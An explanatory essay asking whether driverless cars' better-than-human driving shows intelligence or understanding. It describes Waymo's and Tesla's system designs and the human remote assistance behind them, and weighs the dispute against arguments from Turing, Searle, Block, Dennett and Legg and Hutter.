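# Does driving better than people show that a machine is intelligent? The evidence, and the dispute over pattern matching

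## What the dispute is about and how a driverless car works

A driverless car drives within set limits of place and conditions, with no person responsible for watching the road. Several companies now run such cars as taxis. Waymo, which belongs to Google's parent company Alphabet, opened its service to the public in Denver, San Diego and Tampa in September 2026, bringing its total to 14 cities (Compton, 2026, *Waymo expands driverless robotaxi service to 3 major US cities*). In *Demonstrably Safe AI For Autonomous Driving*, published in December 2025, the company put its rate of serious-injury crashes at less than a tenth of the human rate. Such figures have revived the old argument over machine intelligence. Some people hold that anything that drives better than a person must be intelligent in some sense. Others answer that the car only matches patterns and understands nothing, to which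 some reply that people match patterns too.

Ashok Elluswamy, who leads AI at Tesla, cited a single manoeuvre as evidence of machine intelligence. In June 2026 he showed an audience a clip of the car ahead of a Tesla skidding on a slippery road and hitting a barrier. The Tesla begins to slow while the other car is still sliding out of its path, so simple collision avoidance would not explain the braking. Elluswamy (2026) argued in *Building Foundational Models for Robotics at Tesla* that foreseeing that the car would hit the barrier and come back into the lane "requires extreme intelligence".

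Missy Cummings, an engineer and former fighter pilot who advised the US road safety regulator, takes the opposite view. In *What Self-Driving Cars Tell Us About AI Risks* (IEEE Spectrum, July 2023), she wrote that driving software and chatbots both use statistics to guess what comes next, whether a steering input or a word. She argues that neither can "understand" the situation or the unobserved factors that a person would consider. She expects such systems to cope with common settings but struggle when the world does not match their training data.

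The third reply accepts the description but denies that it counts against the machine. In *Does AI already have human-level intelligence?*, Chen, Belkin and colleagues (2026) wrote that all intelligence, human or artificial, "must extract structure from correlational data". A post on the site Bubbles used that line as its title and questioned it. The paper is about language models, but the point applies to driving too. If a human driver also learned when to brake by picking up regularities from years of traffic, "only pattern matching" does not separate the driver from the car. The neurobiologist Giorgio Gilestro, in *The Mimicry Trap*, goes further and likens the phrase to Thomas Jefferson's dismissal of Phillis Wheatley, an enslaved African woman and an accomplished poet, as a mere imitator. The comparison is a fair warning about a habit of argument, but it does not show that the charge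 is false of any particular machine.

### Four questions that people run together

Much of the dispute comes from confusing four questions: whether the car performs well, whether it is intelligent in general, whether it understands, and whether it is conscious.

Driving performance can be measured by counting crashes, injuries and traffic offences over a known distance, which requires no theory of mind. General intelligence depends on breadth of ability, and both camps largely agree that excelling at one task does little to show it. The roboticist Rodney Brooks pointed out that a machine with human-level general intelligence ought to be able to drive, but a car that drives need not have general intelligence. Chilson and Schwitzgebel (2026), in *Artificial Intelligence as Strange Intelligence*, class driving software as narrow because it could not submit a valid chess move if its cameras were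 shown a chessboard, though they add that people, too, function only in a small range of environments. Even Chen and colleagues, who think that today's language models are generally intelligent, deny that a pocket calculator is, despite its superhuman arithmetic.

The dispute is about understanding, and a claim about understanding means little until the speaker says what the word means. Someone who says that a car understands a junction may mean that it handles the junction reliably, that it has a usable internal model of the junction, or that it consciously grasps what is going on there. The last sense raises the fourth question, whether there is anything it is like to be the car. Nobody quoted above claims that there is, and no crash record could establish it.

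Chen and colleagues argue that people infer one another's understanding from conduct and conversation, never by looking inside heads, and should judge machines the same way. The philosopher Tim Maudlin objected, in the discussion under Daily Nous' *Is Artificial General Intelligence Here?*, that the same output is not enough. We credit other people with intelligence because we have good reason to think they produce their behaviour in roughly the way we produce ours, and what we know about how engineers built a machine is also relevant evidence. If Maudlin is right, we have to look at how the car works. Doing so helps even if he is wrong, because the four questions can have different answers, just as a driving instructor who has had five drinks still understands right of way but is not safe to drive.

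### Terms

Pattern matching means choosing a response because the input resembles earlier inputs, without working out the response from an abstract rule or model. A car is matching patterns if it brakes at a red octagon because braking went with red octagons in its training data. If its software instead looked up who has priority at the junction and concluded that the car had to stop, it would be applying a rule.

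A world model is a system's internal representation of some part of the world. It preserves the structure of that part, and the system can use it to predict what would happen under different actions. If a cyclist is coming up behind a parked van, for example, a driver with a world model can work out that the cyclist will swing out round the van, and that there will be room if the car slows but not if it keeps its speed. Chen and colleagues require only the ability to predict, so they count a system as having a world model if it can answer questions about what would happen if circumstances differed.

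Generalisation means performing well on cases that differ from those seen in training. Elluswamy's example is the first version of Tesla's software for China, which the company shipped with "literally zero China data". His clips show a car there backing a long way down a mountain road until an oncoming vehicle can pass. Clips that a company selects can prove that something is possible, but not how often it goes right. Chinese roads also have a lot in common with the roads Tesla trained on.

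Distribution shift occurs when the mix of situations a system meets differs from the mix in which engineers trained or tested it. In December 2025, for example, a power cut changed driving conditions in San Francisco. Cummings recalled in Physics Today's *Q&A* (2026) that Waymo's cars stopped and waited for remote staff, and that the city went into gridlock.

A driverless car's operating area, which engineers call its operational design domain, consists of the places, roads and weather that its makers designed it for and that it has permission to drive in. Waymo expanded its operating area by nearly 250 square miles across five cities within a week in October 2026 (Lambert, 2026, *Waymo adds nearly 250 square miles of robotaxi coverage in 5 cities*). A street just outside the boundary may be no harder to drive than one just inside it, because the boundary depends on permits and testing as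 well as on what the software can do.

The standard levels of automation come from SAE International, an engineering body, and run from 0 to 5. At Level 2 the software steers, accelerates and brakes while a human driver watches the road and remains responsible. A Level 4 car needs no driver inside its operating area. A Level 5 car, which no company has, would need none anywhere a person could drive. Tesla's *Article 39*, a dossier in support of regulatory approval in Europe, quotes the standard to show that a level expresses "the design intention for the feature" and implies no ranking in sophistication, so a higher level does not by itself mean a more intelligent machine. Tesla has an interest in this reading, because the software it sells to car owners is Level 2, but the reading is correct. The company also runs taxis with nobody at the wheel in Austin, Houston and Dallas, which differ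 from the Level 2 service in who is responsible for the driving.

### One system, step by step

Waymo described its design in the December 2025 post and again in August 2026, in *10 AI Lessons from Driving 200+ Million Fully Autonomous Miles*. Both are the company's accounts of its own product. They are good evidence of what the engineers built each part to do, but much weaker evidence of how well each part works.

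A driverless car first senses its surroundings with cameras, lidar and radar. Cameras pick up colour and writing, such as the colour of a traffic light and the words on a sign. Lidar bounces laser light off surrounding surfaces to measure their shape and distance. Radar measures speed and keeps working in heavy rain, fog and dust. The car also carries a detailed map, which Waymo calls a "prior", the statistician's word for what one believes before new evidence arrives. Because the map already describes the road, the onboard computer can devote its processing to changes such as a sudden detour or a temporary stop sign.

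The sensor data then go to two neural networks, programs whose many numerical settings are learned from examples rather than set by a programmer. The faster one, the sensor fusion encoder, combines camera, lidar and radar readings over time. It outputs a set of objects (vehicles, pedestrians, cones) and embeddings, which are lists of numbers that summarise the readings. In older systems, a programmer decided what to record about a vehicle, perhaps its type, its speed and whether it was signalling. Dmitri Dolgov, Waymo's co-chief executive, said in Understanding AI's *Waymo and Tesla’s self-driving systems are more similar than people think* that no one can write down a sufficient list of variables for driving well. Waymo instead lets training determine what the numbers represent. For a pedestrian, they might include the position of the head, arms and legs, according to the article.

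The slower network is a vision-language model, a model trained on images and text together that can describe and reason about a scene in words. Waymo trained it using Gemini, Google's general-purpose model, and tuned it on driving data. Waymo gives the example of a vehicle on fire in the road ahead. If the lanes are physically clear, a system that looked only for free space would drive on past the flames. The vision-language model can add a signal about what the scene means, and the car takes another route or turns round.

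Burning cars are extremely rare in anyone's driving data, so what the model has learned about them presumably comes largely from Gemini's general training data. This would count as understanding in the sense of reliable performance if the car does it dependably, but Waymo gives no success rate. The example also doesn't show whether the model understands in the sense of having a world model. The network may represent heat, fuel and what could happen next, or it may have learned that people who write about burning cars also write about keeping away from them.

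A vision-language model cannot drive the car by itself. It produces its output piece by piece, which takes a long and unpredictable time, and it is poor at judging exactly where things are. When someone steps out from behind a parked car, the car has to rely on the encoder. Waymo calls this division of labour "thinking fast and slow", after the psychologist Daniel Kahneman's distinction between quick, intuitive judgement and slow, effortful reasoning. Both parts are trained neural networks, and the name is not evidence that the vision-language model deliberates as a person does.

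Both networks feed a third component, the world decoder. It predicts what other road users will do, fills in map detail and generates a trajectory, a path for the car to follow over the next few moments.

Before the car follows that path, a separate layer checks it against physical constraints and traffic law, and blocks it if it would break a limit or risk a collision. Waymo describes this layer as itself "AI-based", drawing on reinforcement learning and on techniques from generative AI. The standards are explicit, but at least some of the machinery that applies them is learned. Waymo does not say how often the layer overrules the decoder.

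### How the system learns

The full-size models are too big to run in a car in real time, so Waymo uses distillation. It trains a large "teacher" model, then uses it to train a smaller "student" that keeps most of the teacher's ability. It makes three such pairs from one underlying model. The Driver goes into the car, the Simulator generates traffic for it to practise in, and the Critic grades its driving.

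Part of the training is imitation. Understanding AI explains that the decoder predicts what the driver did in a recorded situation, and that when the prediction is wrong, a correction passes backwards through the decoder and into both networks that feed it. Over many repetitions, the encoder learns to keep the information that helps with driving and drop the rest.

Imitation is limited because the other cars in a recording cannot react to the software. If it brakes where the recorded driver did not, they carry on as before. Waymo therefore also trains the Driver in closed-loop simulation, where the surrounding traffic reacts to what the Driver does. This training uses reinforcement learning, in which the software tries actions and receives rewards or penalties depending on the results. Waymo also uses the Critic to find poor driving in real journeys. It generates better alternatives to what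 the car did, trains on them, tests the new version in simulation and releases it only after a safety review. Waymo has simulated tens of billions of miles of driving.

Some of those miles involve unusual scenes. In February 2026 Waymo announced a scene generator adapted from Genie 3, a Google DeepMind system that produces interactive 3D environments. Engineers can use it to stage a tornado or an elephant in the road, or to replay a real event and see what would have happened if the car had gone ahead instead of yielding. Waymo calls this product the Waymo World Model, which can be confusing because engineers run it outside the car. Its realism does not show that the network inside the car can work out what would have happened if the car had acted differently. Waymo also uses "world model" for the foundation model from which it derives the Driver. That use is closer to the sense defined above,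 but it is still the company's own label.

### The single-network alternative

Tesla builds its system differently, without lidar or radar. Elluswamy describes one large network that takes in camera video, sound, navigation data and the car's own motion, and outputs the next steering command and the next acceleration. By his illustrative count, it reduces two billion units of input to two. Elluswamy argues that fixed boundaries between modules throw away information, and that nobody can write rules for the many small value judgements in ordinary driving, such as choosing between a giant puddle and a clear oncoming lane. The network also produces extra outputs, such as detected vehicles, a 3D reconstruction and a commentary in words, which engineers inspect when something goes wrong. The *Article 39* dossier uses the terms of both sides of the dispute in one sentence, which says that the network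 "learns patterns and behaviors" that imitate good human driving and that what emerges shows "good understanding" of matters such as safe distance and traffic rules. Tesla supports the claim of "good understanding" with driving performance, which is understanding in the first of the three senses.

*The Era of End-to-End Autonomy* (Nebot and Berrio Perez, 2026) describes the industry moving towards Tesla's approach, from rule-based modules to networks that learn the whole task. Srikanth Thirumalai, Waymo's head of onboard software, said in Axios' *Waymo says there's no AI shortcut to self-driving* (2026) that Waymo had tried pure versions of this design and that they did not meet its safety bar at its scale of operation. Axios noted that Waymo's long head start gives it a commercial reason to say so. The two companies' designs are also more alike than their marketing suggests. Waymo trains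 its three components together, so corrections during training pass through all three, and Understanding AI notes that without the sensor fusion encoder Waymo's design would look very much like Tesla's.

### The people behind the car

Driverless taxis still depend on human staff. According to Waymo's *Advice, not control* (2026), its remote workers do not drive the cars or watch them continuously. The car's software sends a question, a worker replies, and the software can use the advice or reject it. In February 2026 about 70 workers were on duty at any time for 3,000 cars, or one for every 43. A specialist team in the United States deals with collisions and the emergency services. Axios's *Shooting chaos puts spotlight on Waymo's remote human operators* (2026) describes a case in which police at a shooting needed a Waymo moved. An officer in contact with the company switched off the automated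 system and drove the car into a garage. Some US staff can also prompt a stopped car to creep forward at 2 miles an hour, though Waymo told Congress that this had never happened outside training, according to Interaksyon's *Waymo defends use of remote assistance workers in US robotaxi operations*.

Seventy workers could not steer 3,000 cars, so Cummings's conclusion that there is "no such thing as truly self-driving cars" seems too strong if it means that people are secretly doing the driving. A better worry is that the software may hand over the scenes that call for judgement, in which case some of its apparent understanding belongs to the staff. It is impossible to say how much at present. For *Remote Back Seat Operators*, the Office of Senator Edward J. Markey asked seven companies how often their workers step in, and all seven refused to answer. Tesla did disclose that its staff can drive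 a car remotely at up to 10 miles an hour. The software also does not always catch bad advice. Federal investigators found that a Waymo had illegally passed a school bus after a remote worker gave it wrong information.

### Where the label fits

"Pattern matching" describes some of this machinery well. The encoder classifies a shape as a cyclist because it resembles cyclists in the training data. Imitation training pushes the decoder towards what drivers did in similar scenes. The vision-language model probably counts as pattern matching too, although a judgement like "on fire, so keep away" draws on resemblances far more abstract than shapes and colours.

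"Pattern matching" describes the checking layer poorly, because a limit on braking distance applies to a path whether or not anything like that path came up in training. The term also fits poorly with the decoder's forecasts of other road users, since forecasting how a scene will unfold is the job of a world model. Reinforcement learning is another poor fit, because it shapes the Driver by the consequences of its actions, some of them in situations that no car has ever met. A sceptic can answer that the trained network still turns an input into an output, and that practice in simulation may only have given it more patterns to match.

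We can't settle the dispute between the sceptic and the engineer from a diagram of the parts, because a component can do its job by relying on the wrong cues. In The Yale Review's *Jagged Intelligence*, the computer scientist Melanie Mitchell describes a network that classified skin lesions very accurately, in part because photographs of malignant ones more often had a ruler in them. Elluswamy warns that a driving network might similarly learn to brake in response to shaking tree branches. To find out whether it has, someone has to vary the branches and the real hazard separately, or look for a world model inside the trained network.

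## Thought experiments: can a system behave well without understanding?

Philosophers disagree about whether any test of a car's behaviour, however thorough, could show that it understands what it is doing. Some hold that good enough behaviour would show understanding. Others reply by describing imaginary machines that behave impeccably but understand nothing. Most of their examples concern conversation, so they need adapting to apply to a car.

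### Turing's test and the road test

The mathematician Alan Turing (1950), in *Computing Machinery and Intelligence*, began with the question "Can machines think?" and soon put it aside. If the answer depended on how people ordinarily use the words, he wrote, an opinion poll could settle it, which is absurd. He proposed a game instead. In the version people usually discuss, a judge exchanges typed messages with a person and a machine, both out of sight, and tries to tell which is which. His reasoning runs roughly as follows:

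1. "Can machines think?" is too unclear to answer as it stands.
2. Anyone who rejects all behaviour as evidence of thought has no grounds for believing that other people think.
3. In practice we credit people with thought because of what they say and do. Examiners use oral questioning to find out whether a student understands something or has learnt it "parrot fashion".
4. So if a machine answers as well as a person under free questioning, we should treat it as we treat a person.

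Turing offered this as a sufficient condition only. A machine might think in a way so unlike ours that it would fail the game.

Turing designed his game to leave the body out, so the judge can't demand practical demonstrations, whereas a road test consists entirely of them. Turing's judge can also raise almost any subject and follow up on an answer. In his example, an examiner asks the supposed author of a sonnet why it compares someone to a summer's day and not a winter's day. The author replies that nobody wants to be compared to a winter's day. The examiner then points out that Christmas is a winter's day, and having memorised the sonnet wouldn't help the author respond. Ordinary driving rarely involves this kind of follow-up. It mostly repeats the same problems, so someone who wants to probe a car has to choose the scenes deliberately.

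The two tests also set different standards. To pass Turing's, a machine must be indistinguishable from a person, and he expected that it would have to make deliberate mistakes in arithmetic. A self-driving car is meant to drive better than people, so it has no reason to imitate their lapses of attention. Driving better than people shows a high level of skill at a narrower task, without any questioning of the machine, and is therefore not a version of passing Turing's test.

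Turing also discussed an argument about traffic lights. A driver might have a rule to stop at red and go at green, but that rule doesn't cover a fault that shows both at once. He agreed that nobody could write rules of conduct for every such case. He denied that this shows people are not machines, because a thing can obey laws of nature without following a list of rules. Similarly, engineers cannot write down the rule for when to drive through a puddle, but arithmetic still determines what a trained network will do, so the absence of written rules is not evidence that the car understands puddles.

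### Searle's room, and a man in the boot

In *Minds, Brains, and Programs* (1980), the philosopher John Searle argued against what he called strong AI, the view that a computer running the right program literally understands. His immediate target was a Yale program that answered questions about stories. Given a story in which a man is served a burnt hamburger and storms out without paying, the program could answer that he did not eat it, although the story never says so.

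Searle imagined himself locked in a room with Chinese texts and a rulebook in English. People outside pass in questions written in Chinese, which he cannot read. He finds the matching shapes in the rulebook and passes out the shapes it prescribes. With good enough rules, his answers are as good as a native speaker's, and he still understands no Chinese. Loginov, Vasilyev and colleagues (2026), in *Peirce's revenge on the Chinese Room*, put the argument in four steps:

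1. Programs are purely syntactic, meaning that they handle symbols by their form alone.
2. Syntax does not suffice for semantics, that is, for meaning.
3. Understanding requires meaning.
4. So running a program does not suffice for understanding.

The room is meant to support the second step, since Searle, as the man in the room, has the entire program but doesn't understand Chinese. Some critics answered that the whole system, including the rulebook and the scratch paper, understands Chinese even though the man does not. Searle replied that if the man memorised the rulebook and worked outdoors, he would be the whole system and still not know what a single symbol meant.

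Searle remarked that his car and his adding machine "understand nothing: they are not in that line of business". The case is less clear for cars that drive themselves. One objection he considered, the robot reply from Yale, holds that a computer would understand if it were put inside a robot with a television camera to see with and limbs to act with. Searle answered that this concedes that handling symbols is not enough for understanding, because it adds causal connections with the world. He then imagined himself inside the robot, where some of the Chinese symbols he receives come from the camera and some of those he hands back drive the motors. He knows neither fact and follows the rulebook as before.

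A driverless car is very nearly the robot imagined in the robot reply. It has cameras, lidar and radar, it acts on what they register, and its actions change what they register next. It can do fewer things than the Yale robot, which could hammer nails and eat dinner. But its connection with the world is in one way closer, because recordings of real roads shaped the numbers in its networks, whereas programmers wrote the Yale program's knowledge of restaurants by hand.

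Searle's side should reply by imagining a man in the car's boot who does the computer's work by hand. He receives sheets of numbers from the sensors, multiplies and adds them as a rulebook directs, and hands back numbers that set the steering and brakes. He would be far too slow in practice, but the argument requires only that he could do it in principle. He could follow every rule without knowing that he is driving or that some of the numbers represent a child on a scooter. It makes no difference that the rulebook came from training rather than a programmer, because he follows it in the same way. On this view, the car understands nothing, however safely it drives.

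Defenders of the car should say that the man's failure to understand Chinese doesn't show that the whole system fails to understand it. Loginov and colleagues describe a Chinese speaker in whose brain a tiny demon carries the signals between neurons. The speaker still understands Chinese, whether or not the demon does. They suggest Searle could answer that the speaker, unlike the man in the room, remains in touch with the world through perception and action. That answer may save the argument about the sealed room, but it is much weaker against a car, which perceives and acts all the time.

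Loginov and colleagues also doubt that a sealed room could pass Turing's test at all. Suppose the examiner puts a can of Coca-Cola on the table and asks, in Chinese, what is in front of the man. No rulebook written beforehand could contain the answer. Much of a self-driving car's work is identifying what is in front of it. If Searle adds a camera to the room, they argue, either the man has access to the whole program and can start to work out which symbols go with which objects, or he lacks that access and is no longer running the whole system. Searle's answer, given in a 2015 interview, is that the man receives only symbols, as a processor does, and learns nothing about the objects that caused them.

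Searle seems to have the stronger argument here. A man who sees only numbers may notice that some of them rise together, but that will not tell him that they stand for a can. The man in the boot would feel the car brake and might guess what some of his numbers were for. But he would be guessing with his own human mind, so his success would not show that the program understood anything. Loginov and colleagues conclude only that Searle has failed to prove that the right organisation is insufficient for understanding, and they do not claim to have proved that it is sufficient.

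They also point out that Searle means conscious understanding. His argument therefore mostly does not address the other two senses. Searle could accept that the man's sums track a cyclist accurately and predict her path under different actions, while denying that the numbers mean anything to the car. A passenger's safety does not depend on whether he is right. Searle held that brains produce understanding through their physical powers. He did not rule out that other materials have the same powers, and considered this an empirical question. He proposed no way to check, so his followers cannot say what a car would need in order to understand.

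### Block's machine

In *Psychologism and Behaviorism* (1981), the philosopher Ned Block attacked a different claim, that intelligence is just the capacity to respond sensibly to whatever anyone says. He imagined programmers listing every possible hour-long typed conversation in which at least one of the two parties talks sense, then storing the list in a machine. Each time a judge types a sentence, the machine finds a stored conversation that begins with the exchange so far and sends the next line.

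1. If intelligence is the capacity to respond sensibly, anything with that capacity is intelligent.
2. The number of possible conversations of a given length is finite, so a machine could in principle store a sensible reply for every turn.
3. That machine would have the capacity.
4. It would also have "the intelligence of a toaster", because all it does is look things up.
5. So the capacity is not sufficient, and whether behaviour is intelligent depends partly on what produces it.

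Block extended the argument to robots. A creature's eyes could work like a film camera that records grids of black and white dots. Only a finite number of grid sequences is possible in a given time, so programmers could in principle list a response to each. The robot would then act as sensibly as a person in every situation by looking up what to do.

Block compared the machine to a man who plays two chess grandmasters at once and copies each one's moves against the other, so his brilliant play comes from their intelligence. A car steered by a remote driver also relies on someone else's intelligence, but a trained network differs because nobody thought of its particular responses in advance. Block accepted that a machine with its own mechanisms for learning and solving problems would have intelligence of its own, and that Martians could be intelligent even if their minds worked quite differently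 from ours. Maudlin, by contrast, suggested that we should look for roughly our own way of producing behaviour. Block thought it was enough to rule out certain ways, such as looking everything up.

### How large the table would have to be

A driving table would need an entry for each sequence of scenes, because the right response often depends on what happened earlier. A cyclist who has just gone behind a van is out of view, but the car must still allow for her. Suppose that there are only 1,000 distinguishable scenes and that the car meets one of them each second. Two seconds allow 1,000 × 1,000, or a million, sequences. A minute allows

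1,000^60 = (10^3)^60 = 10^180.

The observable universe contains roughly 10^80 atoms. With one entry on each atom, the table would fill 10^100 universes.

Real scenes are far more varied than this. A picture of just 1,000 black or white dots can take 2^1,000 forms, or about 10^301. But physics rules out most sequences of scenes, since a lorry does not become a hedge from one second to the next. Even if only ten scenes could follow any given one, a minute would allow 10^62 sequences, far more than the number of atoms in a two-tonne car, which is less than 10^30.

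So no real car can be a table of this kind. It has to compress, which means treating some situations as alike so that a much smaller set of stored numbers can cover a huge number of situations. A table with 1,000 rows that ignored the past would fit easily in a car, but the car would first have to compress its camera images by sorting them into 1,000 kinds.

This arithmetic rules out the possibility that a car which copes with a wide range of new situations has merely memorised what to do. It must have learned something general. But it could still be matching patterns, because responding to a new scene as one would to similar old ones is also a way of compressing data. Nor does the arithmetic show that the car has learned the right regularity. A network that brakes for shaking branches has compressed its data very efficiently, but it has learned the wrong rule. A car could also pass a short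 or predictable test by memorisation. Three seconds, with 1,000 possible scenes in each, allow only a billion sequences, which a computer can store.

Block had already considered the table's size, and roughly estimated that an hour's conversation would need 10^1500 stored strings. He replied that he was refuting a claim about what intelligence is, and a logically possible machine is enough for that. Daniel Dennett, a philosopher much more sympathetic to machines, suggested amending the claim so that a system counts as intelligent only if it responds sensibly without an exponential explosion of search. Block answered that accepting this amendment would mean accepting his point, because the amended definition depends on what happens inside the machine. He seems right, because the calculation rules out his table as a description of any actual car based on the memory it would need, regardless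 of how well the car drives.

### Dennett's inversion

Dennett's own position starts from the same gap between performance and understanding. In The Atlantic's *'A Perfect and Beautiful Machine'* (2012) he credited Charles Darwin and Turing with discovering "competence without comprehension". With a further claim that he made in a talk for Big Think, the argument goes:

1. Natural selection has produced ever more capable organisms without any understanding of what it was doing.
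2. Computers were once people, who had to understand mathematics to do their jobs. Turing saw that a machine could do the same work without knowing what arithmetic is.
3. So competence does not have to come from comprehension.
4. Comprehension is itself an effect of many competences, and not a separate source of them.

The first three steps support those who doubt that driverless cars understand anything, because a car could be superb at driving in the way a calculator is superb at sums. Dennett added that we are almost always right to expect a person's competence to come from comprehension, which helps explain why good driving by a machine looks like a sign of understanding.

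The fourth step, that comprehension is just a large enough collection of competences, helps the other side. If it is right, the only question is whether the car has enough of them. But Darwin's and Turing's examples support only the third step. They are cases of competence without comprehension, and neither shows comprehension arising from competence. Someone who accepts the fourth step also needs to say how many competences are enough, and a car that can only drive has few.

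Dennett is also known for the intentional stance, which means treating a system as having beliefs and desires when that helps predict its behavior. *The Singleton Fallacy* explains it with a series of examples. We can predict what a piece of wood will do from its weight and size. For a chainsaw, we also consider its function, so we expect the chain to turn when someone pulls the cord. For animals and people, we generally need beliefs and desires as well. We sometimes say that a chainsaw "doesn't want to start", but only for convenience.

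The intentional stance, which treats a thing as having beliefs and desires, is more useful for a driverless car than for a chainsaw. Another driver at a junction might reason that the car has seen her, thinks she is going to turn and wants to let her through. The stance is worth adopting if this predicts what the car does better than any description of its functions that she could use. But it can also lead to wrong predictions. When San Francisco lost power, someone who thought of the Waymos as drivers who wanted to get home would have expected them to edge through the dark junctions. They would have predicted better by knowing that the software stops and requests help when its confidence is low.

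Searle objected that we say an automatic door "knows" when to open because tools are extensions of our own purposes, so saying it doesn't show that the door understands anything. He and Dennett are partly answering different questions. A driver at a junction needs to predict accurately what a self-driving car will do, and she can do that without deciding whether it is conscious.

### Understanding as a compact causal model

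Mitchell and Krakauer (2022), in *The Debate Over Understanding in AI's Large Language Models*, described in more detail what a system without understanding would lack. They wrote that human understanding rests on concepts, which are internal models of things, situations, events and oneself. These models include knowledge of causes, and people use them to predict, generalise, draw analogies, work out what would have happened otherwise and explain themselves to others. The models are also compact. For example, astronomy advanced from Ptolemy's many circles to Kepler's ellipses and then to Newton's short account of gravity, which explained the planets' motion by its cause.

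In driving, the difference might show on a slippery road. One driver has learned from many examples to slow down on wet leaves. Another knows that a car needs its tyres to grip the road to stop, and that leaves reduce that grip. Both slow down for leaves, but the second also has a reason to slow down for spilled grain, even if she has never seen any on a road.

Their main evidence that high scores can mislead came from BERT, an early language model. It did almost as well as people on a test of choosing which of two statements fitted an argument. Researchers then found that many of the answers could be predicted from certain words, such as "not". When they changed the test so that these words no longer helped, BERT's performance fell to roughly the level of guessing. Researchers call relying on such cues shortcut learning. It is a more useful warning about driverless cars than Block's table,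 because it happened in a real network and the researchers could expose it by changing the test.

Mitchell and Krakauer left open whether machines can understand. Large networks might form concepts like ours, or enormous systems of correlations might serve the same purpose without them. In the second case, they suggested, it might make sense to speak of a new, non-human form of understanding. *Understanding Understanding* (2024) points out that they neither defined understanding themselves nor offered a way to evaluate it. Their account is better read as a list of abilities to look for. They judged that the AI systems of 2022 lacked these abilities, but that judgment has not held up well. By 2025 language models were performing at gold-medal level on International Mathematical Olympiad problems, as Keller and Eisenmann note in *Understanding Large Language Models* (2026).

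### Ruling machines out in advance

In their July 2026 survey, Keller and Eisenmann separate ability-based accounts of understanding from model-based ones, following a framework by Huili Chen, Stephen Grimm and colleagues. These correspond closely to understanding as reliable performance and understanding as a usable world model, respectively.

The survey then replies to a common argument against the idea that language models could understand anything, which is that a model trained only to predict the next word can't have complex processes inside. Keller and Eisenmann answer that evolution's basic objectives are as simple as staying alive and reproducing, yet they led to animals that defend territory and form social bonds. Researchers studying the insides of language models have also found intermediate reasoning steps that nobody explicitly trained for. The reply applies equally to a car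 trained to predict what a human driver did next. But it shows only that a simple objective can produce complex processing, not that it always will, since BERT's shortcut also came from training on a simple objective.

Another argument treats understanding as all or nothing, so that one revealing failure proves a system has none. The survey's example is a story about a bag of popcorn labelled "chocolate". Several models correctly said that a person who saw only the label would expect chocolate. When the psychologist Tomer Ullman made the bag transparent, GPT-3.5 often answered as if the person could not see the popcorn. Ullman took such failures as evidence that language models probably cannot track what others believe. Later researchers found that many of the errors disappeared if the story explained that people can see into a transparent bag. Those models had apparently lacked a fact about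 bags rather than the concept of belief. A car that misjudges a tow truck might likewise lack information about tow trucks and still understand traffic well.

These replies rebut people who infer too much from a training objective or a single mistake, but they don't rebut Searle, who relied on neither. He allowed that understanding comes in degrees, and said that his own was good for English, weaker for French, weaker still for German and absent for Chinese. But he claimed that a computer has no understanding at all, whether programmers wrote its program or training produced it.

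### From possible machines to actual cars

Searle's room and Block's table are imaginary, but one coherent counterexample is enough to refute the claim that good behaviour amounts to understanding by definition. No crash rate, however low, can therefore guarantee that a car understands the road. But a coherent counterexample is not evidence about any particular case. A stranger who chats fluently in Chinese could, logically, have memorised a rulebook, yet people don't treat that possibility as a reason to doubt that she understands the language.

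Driving tests can help us choose between explanations of a car's performance only if those explanations predict different behaviour. A car that has memorised its routes should do worse as soon as the roadworks move. A car with a usable world model should cope with unfamiliar combinations of familiar things, such as a cyclist carrying a ladder. Searle's hypothesis that the car drives well without consciously understanding anything predicts the same driving as its denial, so the car's driving cannot be evidence for or against it.

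## Definitions of intelligence, and driving as a milestone

Even setting aside understanding and consciousness, whether a driverless car is intelligent depends on the definition of intelligence, and psychologists have proposed many. In *Universal Intelligence*, Legg and Hutter (2007) compared ten definitions and found that they share the idea of an individual pursuing goals in an environment it does not fully know in advance. They summarized this by defining intelligence as an agent's ability to achieve goals in a wide range of environments. A driverless taxi achieves its goals very well but in a small range of environments, so whether it counts as intelligent depends on how heavily one weighs breadth against skill.

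### A score across all environments

Shane Legg and Marcus Hutter, both later senior researchers at Google DeepMind, turned their sentence into a formula:

Υ(π) = Σ 2^(−K(μ)) × V(π, μ), summed over every environment μ in the set E

- π is the agent, which can be anything that receives observations and rewards and chooses actions.
- μ is an environment, which supplies the observations and rewards. A city street with points for arriving safely could be one. A much simpler one is a game in which the player guesses how many of two tossed coins will land heads, and keeps the coins if the guess is right.
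- E is the set of all environments that a computer program can describe and whose rewards never add up to more than 1.
- V(π, μ) is the total reward the agent can expect in that environment, so it lies between 0 and 1.
- K(μ) is the length in bits of the shortest program that describes the environment, known as its Kolmogorov complexity. A string of a trillion zeros has a short description, and a long random string does not.
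- Υ, the Greek letter upsilon, is the agent's "universal intelligence".

The weight 2^(−K(μ)) halves with every extra bit of K(μ), so simple environments count for far more than complicated ones. Legg and Hutter justify this by Occam's razor, the principle of preferring the simplest explanation that fits the evidence. People asked to continue the series 2, 4, 6, 8 answer 10, although a more complicated formula fits the same four numbers and gives 58. The weights favor agents that choose the simpler pattern in this way.

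Legg and Hutter apply the formula to Deep Blue, IBM's chess computer. Deep Blue can expect a high reward in chess, but chess has little weight because it takes a fairly long program to describe. Deep Blue does badly in every other environment, so its total is very low.

A car that can only drive is in the same position, because driving adds very little to its score. Suppose, as a rough illustration, that a program of 1,000 bits could describe city traffic. That is about 125 characters of text, and a real description would be far longer. Perfect driving would then add at most 2^−1,000, or about 10^−301, to the car's score. A game that takes 20 bits to describe can add up to 2^−20, about one in a million, so being even slightly better at that game would add more than driving perfectly. Counting every town and every kind of weather as a separate environment hardly helps the car, because each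 of those programs would have to contain the same description of traffic.

Legg and Hutter also consider a very basic learner, which keeps a table of the rewards that followed each action and usually repeats the most rewarding one. They rank it above Deep Blue because it can pick up simple regularities in almost any environment. By the same reasoning, it would outrank a car that can only drive, even though it would drive worse than the car. The formula measures breadth, so a low score doesn't mean that a car drives badly.

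The choice of weights is harder to defend. *A Decision Theoretic Perspective on Artificial Superintelligence* (2025) supports relating intelligence to decisions in many environments but rejects the appeal to Occam's razor. Trying the simplest explanation first may be sensible, but that doesn't mean a trivial guessing game should count for more than city traffic. The weights also depend on the programming language used to describe the environments. In a language with a one-bit command meaning "city traffic", driving would carry enormous weight and the car would score well. Legg and Hutter accept that changing the language can change which of two agents scores higher. They suggested keeping the language simple, but said nobody had yet found an elegant solution.

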